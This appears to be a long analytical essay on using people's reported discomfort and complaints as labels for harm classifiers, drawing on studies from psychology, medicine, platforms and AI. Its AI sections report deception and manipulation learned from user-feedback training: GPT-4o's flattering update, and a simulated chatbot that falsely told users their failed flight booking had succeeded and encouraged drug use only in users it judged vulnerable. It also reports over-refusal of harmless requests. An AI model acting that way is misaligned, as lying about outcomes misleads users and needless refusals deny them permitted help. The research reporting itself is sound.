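After four weeks, people with friendly chatbots did not clearly differ from people with unfriendly ones on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being. This is another case of enjoyment without lasting benefit, although an unfriendly chatbot may be the wrong comparison for someone who would otherwise have called a friend.

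Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after adjusting for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. But people chose how long to chat, and someone whose social life was getting worse might well have chatted more. The study also randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, which should give better evidence of cause. One version of the paper describes small effects of these assigned conditions, but another, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found no significant effects.

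The strongest evidence of harm comes from a French experiment with a control group. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to the chatbots enjoyed the conversations.

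Loneliness and life satisfaction are also self-reported, so in this experiment one report from a person contradicts another. The answers about loneliness are better evidence of harm because they concern the person's life instead of the conversation, and because the researchers could compare them with a control group. The number of dinners eaten alone is better still because, although people may misremember it, they don't have to decide how to rate a feeling on a scale.

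The chatbot may not be the whole explanation, because the participants also had to spend a month dwelling on their personal lives. A group that kept a diary would have helped to separate the two effects, and a smaller trial included one. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes 296 first-year university students who spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, but it didn't make students lonelier and seemed to ease bad moods.

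Other studies are more favourable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which companion chatbots temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger did. It also cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion reported better well-being than students without one. But people can feel less lonely after each conversation and still be lonelier after a month.

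The choice of questionnaire can also decide whether a harm appears. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported feeling more isolated in answer to a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use made no significant difference, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who turn to AI companions for support. The second result is a reason for caution about this finding, since some of these people may have turned to the companions because they were already unhappy.

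### Trigger warnings, exposure therapy and popular teachers

People can also be upset by things that do them no lasting harm, or even help them. A trigger warning tells readers or viewers that something distressing is coming. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of 12 studies. Warnings reliably made people more anxious before they saw the material, but didn't change how upsetting they found it or how well they understood it. Warnings also didn't reliably lead people to avoid the material, and under some conditions people were more likely to look at it.

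If a developer asked people how they felt just after reading a warning, the warning would look harmful. The studies offer little evidence that warnings do lasting damage, but most measured feelings over minutes, so they can't rule out slower effects, such as a habit of expecting to be hurt. Someone who counts every anxious minute as a harm will also count the brief anxiety that a warning causes.

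Exposure therapy is a clearer example because the treatment itself is distressing. In one form, a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder repeatedly describes the traumatic event in detail and gradually returns to safe places they have been avoiding. Mark Powers and colleagues (2010) pooled 13 trials of this treatment with 675 patients and found that the average treated patient did better than 86% of patients in the control groups.

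Edna Foa and colleagues (2002) tested whether patients who got worse early in treatment were being harmed. Of 76 women treated after an assault, about one in ten had clearly worse post-traumatic stress symptoms after they began reliving the assault in therapy, and about one in five had worse anxiety. These women eventually benefited about as much as the others and were no more likely to drop out. A classifier trained on ratings from the early sessions would have flagged this effective treatment as harmful.

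The treatment helps these patients partly because they have agreed to it, a therapist controls the pace, and they learn that the memory can't hurt them. A stranger who sends a rape survivor a graphic description of an assault may cause the same 9 out of 10 on a distress scale without any of these conditions. Because the rating can be the same in both cases, the label has to take the circumstances into account.

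Accurate criticism is often unwelcome too. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave lower ratings to the replies that left them more willing to apologise. Education offers better evidence, because exam results don't depend on whether a student liked the teacher. Scott Carrell and James West's *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010) studied 10,534 students at the U.S. Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors for its compulsory courses. Professors whose students did well in the current course tended to get good ratings from them, but those students later did worse in more advanced courses. Students who gave lower ratings had often learned more of what they needed later.

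We can't tell from a low rating given on the day whether the teaching was bad or the work was hard in a way that helps students a year later. This doesn't mean that unpopular teachers are good or that chatbots should be rude, since a cruel comment on an essay can be both painful and useless.

### Insults that add up

None of this shows that people who complain about abuse are overreacting. *The Consequences of Perceived Discrimination for Psychological Well-Being* (Michael Schmitt and colleagues, 2014) combined 328 results from 144,246 people. Those who reported more discrimination tended to have worse well-being, with a correlation of −0.23. The correlation was −0.24 among disadvantaged groups and −0.10 among advantaged groups.

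People who are depressed may notice or remember more slights, which would produce a correlation even if discrimination did no damage. In 2017, the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld raised a similar objection to research on microaggressions (small, often unintended slights), arguing that people prone to negative emotions may both perceive more of them and have worse mental health. Studies that follow people over time partly address this objection. When Schmitt and colleagues looked only at studies that adjusted for earlier well-being, the correlation weakened to −0.15 but didn't disappear. Lasting differences in personality could still explain some of the remaining correlation.

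Across experiments with a total of 2,640 people, leading participants to think that discrimination against them was widespread lowered their well-being by a quarter of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. Blaming a single setback on discrimination was no worse for them than blaming themselves. The experiments changed what people believed rather than how others treated them, but the results suggest that a sense of constant hostility does more damage than an isolated incident.

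A few researchers have avoided relying on victims' memories. Jacob Bor and colleagues (2018) compared dates of police killings in the United States with surveys of people who lived in the same state. After each killing of an unarmed Black American, Black adults reported an average of 0.14 more days of poor mental health per month. White adults' mental health didn't change, and neither did Black adults' after killings of armed people. The researchers took the dates from records, so the pattern can't be due to gloomy respondents remembering more killings. This is strong evidence that hostile events can harm people who weren't directly involved, though a police killing is far worse than an insult on a forum.

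The evidence makes it likely that repeated online hate damages mental health, but it isn't good enough to estimate how much harm a given number of comments does. Researchers cannot ethically assign people at random to years of racist abuse, so the evidence will remain less direct than the evidence for a vaccine's side effects.

Harm that builds up is especially difficult for a classifier that reads one message at a time. A woman with a foreign accent might get ten sneering comments a day about how she speaks. Each one irritates her for a moment, and an annotator who sees only one of them sensibly rates it 1 out of 10. After six months she has stopped speaking in meetings. If $H(n)$ is the harm done by $n$ comments, this is a case where

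$$H(n) > n \times H(1)$$

so adding up the individual labels still gives too low a total. A single mild complaint from her could be the only visible sign of a much larger problem.

Repeated exposure to hate speech can also make people less likely to object to it. Wiktor Soral, Michał Bilewicz and Mikołaj Winiewski (2018) found in two national surveys in Poland that people who encountered more hate speech were less bothered by it and more prejudiced against the groups it targeted. An experiment also supported the explanation that exposure makes people less sensitive to hate speech. Regular readers of a forum full of hate speech might therefore complain less as they become more hostile to the people it describes.

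### Instagram's two sets of figures

Large platforms have their own evidence on how far complaints and rules diverge. In 2021, Instagram asked nearly 238,000 users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. Its owner, Meta, was also publishing estimates of how often people saw posts that broke its rules. In a 2023 lawsuit against Meta, 33 American states compared the survey results with those estimates.

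| | Users who recalled it in the past seven days | Views of content that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Bullying** | 28.3% saw it, and 8.1% were targets | 0.05–0.06% |
| **Self-harm** | 6.7% saw it | Less than 0.05% |

The states argued that the published figures misled the public about how common these experiences were. Meta argued that surveys of users' perceptions and counts of rule-breaking content measure different things.

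Much of the gap could come from arithmetic. The survey counts people over a week, while the published figure counts single views, and people see a lot of posts in a week. If a share $p$ of views breaks the rules and someone sees $n$ posts, the chance of seeing at least one that does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.055% and a user sees 600 posts a week, which is fewer than 90 a day, the chance is about 28%, almost exactly the survey's figure for bullying. The calculation assumes that rule-breaking posts are spread evenly, though in practice some users see far more of them than others. But it shows that the same platform can have a rate of one in 2,000 views and a rate of more than one in four users.

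Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned to advise Instagram, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the company's rules missed much of what hurt young people. In the survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Many of these advances come in private messages, which a count of views is unlikely to capture. Other upsetting comments don't break any rule. When Béjar's teenage daughter posted about cars, someone told her to "get back to the kitchen". The comment upset her, but he thought it was far from violating the company's policies.

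The survey has its own weaknesses. People who have had a bad week may be more willing to answer, and some may count an experience from two weeks ago. "Bullying" can also mean anything from a death threat to a heated argument about football. Neither set of figures was checked against outcomes.

In-app complaints captured even less. In an email to Meta's leaders in October 2021, Béjar wrote that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week, that 1% of those users had reported it, and that the company removed the content in 2% of the reported cases. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have had a bad experience, 51 would have reported it, and one would have had the content removed. A classifier trained on the reports would have had examples from only 1% of the users with bad experiences, and one trained on removals would have had almost none.

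### When a lack of complaints means least

Victims report a harm only if someone asks them and they are already worse off by then. They must also notice the change, connect it to its cause and mind enough to speak up.

Delayed harms go unreported when people are asked before they could have noticed them. The Air Force students, for example, filled in their ratings before they had taken the next course. Hidden harms go unreported because the victim never sees the alternative, as when a chatbot steers a borrower towards an expensive loan without mentioning the cheaper one. When the cause is pleasant, as with flattery, people may notice that they feel lonelier but have no reason to suspect the chatbot. When harm builds up from many small events, the victim may know that something is wrong but have no single message to report.

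Harm to third parties is the hardest case, because even perfect reports from every user would miss it. If someone talks to a chatbot and decides not to apologise to their partner, the partner never talked to the chatbot. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied anti-refugee posts on the Facebook page of a far-right German party. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks on refugees rose more in places where more people used Facebook. This link disappeared during local internet and Facebook outages. Readers who agreed with the posts had no reason to flag them, and the refugees who were attacked may never have seen them.

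## What happens when reported discomfort becomes a target?

People sometimes complain, or keep quiet, for reasons that have little to do with how they feel. A complaint can win an insurance payout, get an opponent's post removed or cost a hospital money. An employee who expects to lose her job for complaining may say nothing.

Take the earlier example, in which people complain about 80 of every 1,000 messages. The number of complaints is

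$$C = H r_H + S r_S$$

Here $H$ is the number of harmful messages (100) and $S$ the number of harmless ones (900). People complain about a share $r_H$ of the harmful messages (60%) and a share $r_S$ of the harmless ones (about 2%).

If people benefit from complaining, both shares can rise without any change in the messages. If a company pays its managers to keep $C$ low, they can remove harmful messages or make the "report" button harder to find. Hiding the button might halve both shares. Complaints would then fall from 80 to 40, even though the same 100 messages would do the same harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target.

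### Whiplash claims in Saskatchewan

Until the end of 1994, people hurt in car crashes in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan could claim money for pain and suffering. On 1 January 1995, the province switched to a no-fault insurance system without those payments. *Effect of eliminating compensation for pain and suffering* (Cassidy et al., 2000) studied 7,462 claims made before and after the change for whiplash, a neck injury people get when a collision jerks the head back and forth.

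| | Last six months with payments | First six months without | Next six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per 100,000 people | 417 | 302 | 296 |
| Median days until the claim closed | 433 | 194 | 203 |

The claim rate fell by about 28% immediately. Over the year after the change, it was 43% lower for men and 15% lower for women.

A claim doesn't measure pain, so the drop in claims doesn't show that more than a quarter of the earlier claimants were faking. Someone with a sore neck may not bother with the paperwork when there is less to gain, even though their neck hurts just as much. A claim can also stay open for months because two lawyers are negotiating over it.

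Cassidy and colleagues found that, under both systems, claims took longer to close when people had worse neck pain, worse physical functioning or symptoms of depression. So closing a claim is related to recovering. But that pattern comes from comparing people within the same system, so we can't use it to determine how much of the 200-plus-day difference between the systems came from faster healing and how much from less haggling.

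Some people may really have recovered faster. Having to prove for a year that you are in pain could plausibly make the pain harder to forget. *The Effect of Financial Compensation on Health Outcomes following Musculoskeletal Injury* (Murgatroyd, Casey and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 29 studies that followed injured people for at least six months, none of which linked compensation to better health. It found strong evidence that people involved in compensation claims had worse psychological health, moderate evidence of worse physical function, and only limited evidence of more pain. These grades describe the quality and consistency of the studies, not the size of the differences.

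People in a worse state have more reason to file a claim, so the causality may run in reverse. Murgatroyd and colleagues mention this problem, and their review can't rule it out.

In the late 1990s, researchers in Lithuania found that symptoms after car crashes were brief and went away by themselves. Few Lithuanians had heard of whiplash or could expect money for it, so the finding encouraged the view that insurance and publicity produce much of the chronic whiplash seen elsewhere. *Is Chronic Whiplash-Associated Disorder Associated with Central Nervous System Impairments?* (Samusyte, Ciceliene and colleagues, 2025) revisited the question in 45 people who had visited an emergency department in Kaunas after crashes between 2008 and 2010. Awareness of whiplash was still low, and insurers covered only severe injuries such as fractures.

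About eight months after the crash, 71% of the people involved still had at least one symptom. Persistent neck pain affected 36%, close to the 38% in an international review, so lasting neck pain can evidently occur without the prospect of a payout. Yet nobody was still on sick leave, and the group's ratings of overall pain in the past week were no longer clearly different from those of 50 people who hadn't crashed.

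Only 71 of the 219 people invited took part, and those with worse symptoms may have been more likely to join. Still, the results fit the view that money and expectations affect what people do about pain more than whether they have it. If so, the number of claims or days off work would depend on the insurance system as well as on how much neck pain people have. Similarly, if a chatbot company started giving refunds to users who reported distress, the refunds would change what its labels measure, even if every user was honest.

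### Flags from people who aren't upset

People on a social media platform can complain about a post that hasn't bothered them, and they can organise others to do the same. In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other critics of the government. Its members had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against these critics to try to get Facebook to remove their accounts.

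A platform that automatically hides any post with 50 flags lets any 50 people hide whatever posts they choose. If its engineers then train a classifier on flags from a network's campaign against critics of the Vietnamese government, the damage can outlast the campaign. The classifier would learn to treat such criticism as harmful and would keep flagging it, even when it came from people the network had never heard of.

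The platform could give less weight to users whose earlier flags were wrong, but it would need evidence other than flags to decide which ones were wrong.

### Pain as the "fifth vital sign"

American hospitals in effect ran a national experiment in making discomfort reports a target. Nurses routinely check four vital signs, which are temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. *Pain as the fifth vital sign* credits James Campbell of the American Pain Society with proposing in 1996 that pain be added. Doctors were leaving a lot of pain untreated, and he wanted them to ask about it regularly. Clinicians were supposed to accept the patient's report and act on it.

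The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, adopted the idea three years later. In 2001 the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, introduced standards for managing pain. According to *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship*, nurses then had to assess pain as an objective sign instead of a subjective symptom.

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, uses a patient survey called HCAHPS to compare hospitals. Its pain questions, quoted in Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017*, included how often the patient's pain was "well controlled" and how often staff did "everything they could" to help. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began publishing hospitals' scores in 2008 and in 2012 began using them to adjust what it paid each hospital, according to its *Development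 of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure* (2017).

A nurse can lower a pain score by repositioning a patient, treating an infection or waiting for a wound to heal. A strong opioid works faster, but it can stop a patient's breathing or cause addiction. A doctor who looks only at the score will see the drug's benefit but not these risks.

Hector Vila and colleagues (2005) described a cancer hospital in Florida that began basing treatment on patients' numerical pain ratings. Satisfaction with pain treatment rose from 4.13 to 4.38 out of 5, but cases of oversedation from opioids more than doubled, from 11 to 24.5 per 100,000 days of inpatient care. In 94% of these cases, records showed that the patient had become less alert beforehand. Staff could have used this as a warning sign, but treatment was based on the pain rating.

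Oversedation remained rare, at about one case for every 4,000 days of care. The study also compared one hospital at two different times, so staff may simply have become better at noticing and recording bad reactions. Even so, a hospital judged only on satisfaction would have mistaken this result for a complete success.

Scoring pain didn't reliably improve its treatment, either. Richard Mularski and colleagues compared medical records from before and after the new policy at a veterans' clinic in Los Angeles and detected no improvement in how staff assessed or treated pain.

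### Did the survey lead doctors to prescribe more opioids?

Many clinicians thought that tying hospital payments to patients' reports of pain control encouraged opioid prescribing. *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic* quotes a hospital doctor who described a culture in which staff had to control pain and it "doesn't matter what dose of pain medication we use". The same doctor believed that a hospital "does not get paid" if patients' pain isn't well controlled. That overstates the policy, which adjusted payments instead of withholding them, but doctors prescribe according to what they think the rules are.

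In 2016 the agency announced that it would remove the pain questions from the payment formula, starting with the 2018 financial year. It said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions influenced prescribing, but it wanted to remove any financial pressure that clinicians "may feel". The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the decision and wrote in *CMS Removes Pain Management Questions from HCAHPS Survey* (2016) that the public scores may have added to opioid use.

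The best evidence against the clinicians' view appeared the next year. According to NEJM Journal Watch, researchers matched insurance records for 31,481 surgical patients at 47 Michigan hospitals with the hospitals' survey scores. They sorted the hospitals into five groups by the amount of opioids their patients obtained in the 30 days after going home. *No correlation between HCAHPS pain scores, opioid prescribing rates, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 69.5% of patients in the group that prescribed least said their pain was "always" well controlled, compared with 69.1% in the group that prescribed most.

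A before-and-after comparison supports the same conclusion. OR Manager reports that 43 Michigan hospitals cut the average prescription after nine common operations from 26 opioid pills to 18. Patients took only about half of the pills they received, and their ratings of pain and satisfaction didn't change.

These studies make it hard to argue that hospitals could raise their scores by sending patients home with more pills. But they don't rule out that the scores affected prescribing. If every hospital in Michigan had responded to the survey by prescribing more, their scores could still have been similar. The survey also asks about pain during the hospital stay, while the researchers counted drugs that patients obtained afterwards, so the heavier sedation on the ward that Vila and colleagues saw wouldn't appear in the data.

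Together, the two sets of findings raise a more worrying possibility, that a target can change behaviour for the worse even if nobody hits it. Doctors may have prescribed extra opioids to raise a score that the extra opioids didn't improve.

David Baker, a Joint Commission representative quoted in AHA (2016), defended the Commission's role by pointing out that its standards never required doctors to treat pain with drugs. Opioid prescriptions had also been rising for at least a decade before 2001, so the standards can't have started the increase, though they may have contributed to it. By 2004 the Commission had dropped the "fifth vital sign" wording from its manual, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *7 things to know about the history of The Joint Commission*.

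Under its later requirements, which hospitals had to meet by January 2018, numerical scales alone are inadequate and hospitals must assess how pain affects what patients can do, according to *Cancer pain assessment and management*. A patient too drugged to sit up would do badly on this assessment despite scoring well on a pain scale.

Medicare replaced its pain questions with ones about how often staff had talked to patients about their pain. Opioids can't directly improve the answers to the new questions. But Congress was wary of anything resembling the old ones, so it passed a law that, as HFMA explains, kept the new questions out of the public comparisons and the payment formula.

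### GPT-4o's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the few detailed company accounts of how user ratings contributed to a faulty model.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

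A simple version of the arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose the total score is

$$R = (1-w)M + wU$$

where $M$ is the main signal, $U$ is the signal from users' ratings, and $w$ is the weight on users' ratings. A woman asks whether her business plan is any good, and it isn't. An honest answer gets 8 on the main signal and 4 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If $w$ is 0.1, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If $w$ is 0.5, the flattering one wins by 7.5 to 6. The two answers tie when $w$ is about 0.29, so a moderate change in the weights can reverse what the model learns.

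Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial couldn't provide an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had helped train the model.

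OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment. So nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The episode doesn't justify ignoring users, because their feedback after the release was among the signals that alerted OpenAI to the problem. That feedback was useful as a warning because no model was being trained to prevent it at that point.

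OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who regret a decision a week later, but it won't help with those who never find out that they were misled. Sharma and colleagues found that such users tend to give a thumbs-up.

### A chatbot that lies about your booking

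Real products change too often, and in too many ways at once, to isolate the effect of users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues therefore trained models in a simulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already been through safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the answers, and the team repeatedly retrained the chatbot to get better ratings.

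In one scenario, a user wants to book a flight, but the booking software fails with an error the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted that something had gone wrong. After training, the chatbot got good ratings from users who had no ticket. It often told them that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

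In other scenarios, the trained chatbot encouraged people to use drugs or steal if they seemed to want encouragement, and agreed with their political views, however extreme. These behaviors appeared after only a few rounds of training.

The team then made the simulation more realistic by assuming that most users would rate such encouragement badly. Even when only 2% of users would reward it, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of not seeing a single vulnerable user:

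$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

Standard tests for flattery and toxicity also often failed to detect the change. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved models' scores on safety tests but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations with another AI model worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

The simulated users were simpler than real people. The team had a language model describe the vulnerable ones in ways that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify than real vulnerable people would be. In one scenario, users who took up a harmful habit always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The experiments don't measure how often this happens in commercial chatbots, but they show that training on approval can produce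 it without anybody intending it. The booking scenario is also plausible for ordinary users, because even a sensible person can't see an error that the chatbot concealed.

### False alarms on African American English

A classifier trained on other people's discomfort can also learn to treat a way of speaking as harmful. The best-known evidence is a 2019 paper by Maarten Sap and colleagues, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises its findings. In widely used training data, features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels. Models trained on these data were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in the dialect or by people who identified themselves as African American.

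The annotators were part of the problem. They were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably written in. Before that, they had been guessing how a remark would come across without knowing how its intended readers talk. A greeting between friends can then enter the training data as an insult, although neither friend felt any discomfort.

The problem hasn't gone away. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a free model from the Detoxify family. On average, it scored text in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as text in standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". Such averages can exaggerate bias if the two collections of text differ in content as well as dialect, and a ratio can be large even when both scores are close to zero. Ghimire also built a tool that lets people adjust the score at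 which a comment is removed. It shows how applying one threshold to everybody, which looks fair, can lead a moderator to remove more comments from the group whose writing the model scores as more toxic.

Tests that hold the vocabulary fixed are more convincing. HateCheck, a set of test sentences, includes slurs that members of a group use about themselves with pride or affection. Sabadin and colleagues report that four models tested in 2021 correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of these sentences as harmless. The same models classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because ordinary training data contain so much of it.

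Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems, including two recent models built for this job, in eleven languages. They measured how well each system ranked harmful sentences above similar-looking harmless ones, and compared this with the accuracy of a single native speaker. The systems fell reliably short of the native speaker in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet.

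Two of the three authors work at Tuteliq, a vendor in this field. Their preferred remedy, judging messages by what they do rather than how they are worded, is untested. But they make a good point about targets. A system that can't process a language may flag almost nothing in it, and so produce few false alarms. If a company reports only false alarms, the users it serves worst can appear to be the most fairly treated.

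### Refusing harmless requests

Chatbots can avoid complaints by declining to help. Annotators asked only which answer is less harmful will rarely object to "I can't help with that", so training on their judgements favours refusal. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their earlier chatbot often avoided difficult questions, which they attributed to crowd workers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests.

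People with harmless questions lose out. Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe requests for a test called XSTest. Many contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe requests and partly refused another 22%. Llama 2 is an old model, so its refusal rate doesn't show how today's chatbots behave. But many companies now also use guardrails, which are separate models that check requests and answers. These can wrongly block a harmless request that the chatbot would have answered.

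More recently, in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) used sentences from ordinary web pages to test three guardrails, along with four filters that developers use to remove unwanted text before training a model. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and said which they would remove. They would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of those the filters flagged.

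These figures aren't general error rates, because the team deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so clear-cut cases are underrepresented. Two students are also a very small panel, and some of their reasons are debatable. One wanted to keep an advert for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, but a company could reasonably decide that its chatbot doesn't need to write such adverts. The test also used stray sentences from the web, whereas guardrails normally judge requests and answers in a chat.

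### Whose words the filters remove

The larger part of the audit compared how often the systems flagged sentences mentioning different groups. It used 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so all the rates are high.

| Share of sentences flagged | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock (a list of sexual words) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
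| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Stranisci and colleagues argue that the systems erase marginalised people from training data, then suppress mentions of them again when people use the models. The pattern is consistent across guardrails from different organisations, but these are raw rates. If the web contains more escort adverts that mention women than men, a filter that correctly caught every advert would flag women more often too. The most extreme result, that Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, needs particular caution because the team included regions with as few as 50 sentences, and a handful of similar websites could produce such a high rate.

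Annotators' discomfort isn't to blame for all of this. Shutterstock's filter is a word list, and Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy. Of the four filters, Dolma, a classifier trained on data from Jigsaw, has the clearest link to Perspective. It flagged 8.1% of the sentences about Central Americans, while the word list flagged 99.3%. Replacing annotators' ratings with a list of forbidden words would have made that particular problem much worse.

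False alarms are also unusually hard to notice when a filter screens training data. Someone whose comment disappears from a news site can see this and may complain. But when a filter drops a woman's blog post from a training set, she never finds out, and neither do the users who later ask the chatbot about its subject. The company receives no complaints, so a team judged by complaints has no reason to fix the filter.

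## How should a harm classifier collect, combine and check these reports?

A team that judges its filter by complaints will miss errors that nobody complains about, so it needs labels that record more than whether someone objected. Annotators' labels depend heavily on the question and instructions they are given.

### One rule or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) describes two ways to instruct annotators. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators are encouraged to give their own views, while under prescriptive guidelines they all apply one rule, whatever they think of it. Descriptive labels are suited to studying how people differ over hate speech, and prescriptive labels to enforcing a website's policy.

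To illustrate the difference, the team split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to answer "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" A control group answered that same question with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
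|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People given the short definition agreed with each other no more often than people asked for their opinions. Apparently they read the definition but still used their own judgement. Perspective's raters also worked from a brief definition. Röttger and colleagues warn that if a project doesn't choose between surveying opinions and applying one rule, its labels will be neither a proper survey nor a consistent application of the rule.

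Detailed guidelines make labels more consistent, but if they left out disabled people, annotators could agree perfectly while missing every attack on them. Surveys of opinion are hard to scale because a representative one needs dozens or even hundreds of people for each item. Sap and colleagues had 641 annotators in their main study, but only 15 posts.

A harm classifier needs both kinds of guideline. Nobody can train an annotator to have the right feeling, so questions about discomfort should leave the answer to the annotator. Annotators need written definitions and examples to judge whether a message is likely to cost someone money or put them in danger, because that is closer to a question of fact.

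### A form with separate fields

Suppose an annotator reads a crude joke about traffic wardens and a friendly note asking an elderly widow to send £2,000 to a man who has been charming her over the phone.

| Field | Question | Joke | Note to the widow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt discomfort | How unpleasant was this for you to read, from 0 to 10? | 4 | 0 |
| Expected reaction | How upset would the person it targets be, from 0 to 10? | 2 | 0 |
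| Harm | Who, if anyone, would end up worse off, and how? | Nobody | The widow, who would lose her savings |
| Severity | How bad would that be, and how long would it last? | – | Serious and probably permanent |

If the form had only one box, marked "harmful", the annotator might well tick it for the joke but not for the note. With four fields, a developer can train one model to predict discomfort and another to predict harm.

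The question about other people's reactions names a person, because annotators who imagine "any other people" may each imagine someone different. The answer about harm is still a guess about consequences, so the developer should store it as one. Annotators also need a way to say they can't tell without seeing the rest of the conversation.

Some hate-speech projects already record how strong an attack is and which group it targets. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe these projects in *From Noise to Nuance*, a position paper that reviews 101 papers on subjective labelling. They recommend asking annotators to explain their labels and to add their own when the official ones don't fit. They don't test whether a classifier trained on richer labels makes fewer mistakes.

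Longer forms also take more time. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), workers rated comments on ten scales. The median worker took 49 minutes to rate 26 comments, or nearly two minutes each. A company with millions of messages could use the full form for a carefully chosen sample and a shorter one for the rest.

### Asking annotators where a judgement comes from

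In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 online workers to examine how their own lives affected their labels, which they call reflexive annotating. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and abilities, and how these had affected them. They then rated the fairness of two adverts, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product, before highlighting the passages that had influenced them and explaining which parts of their background mattered.

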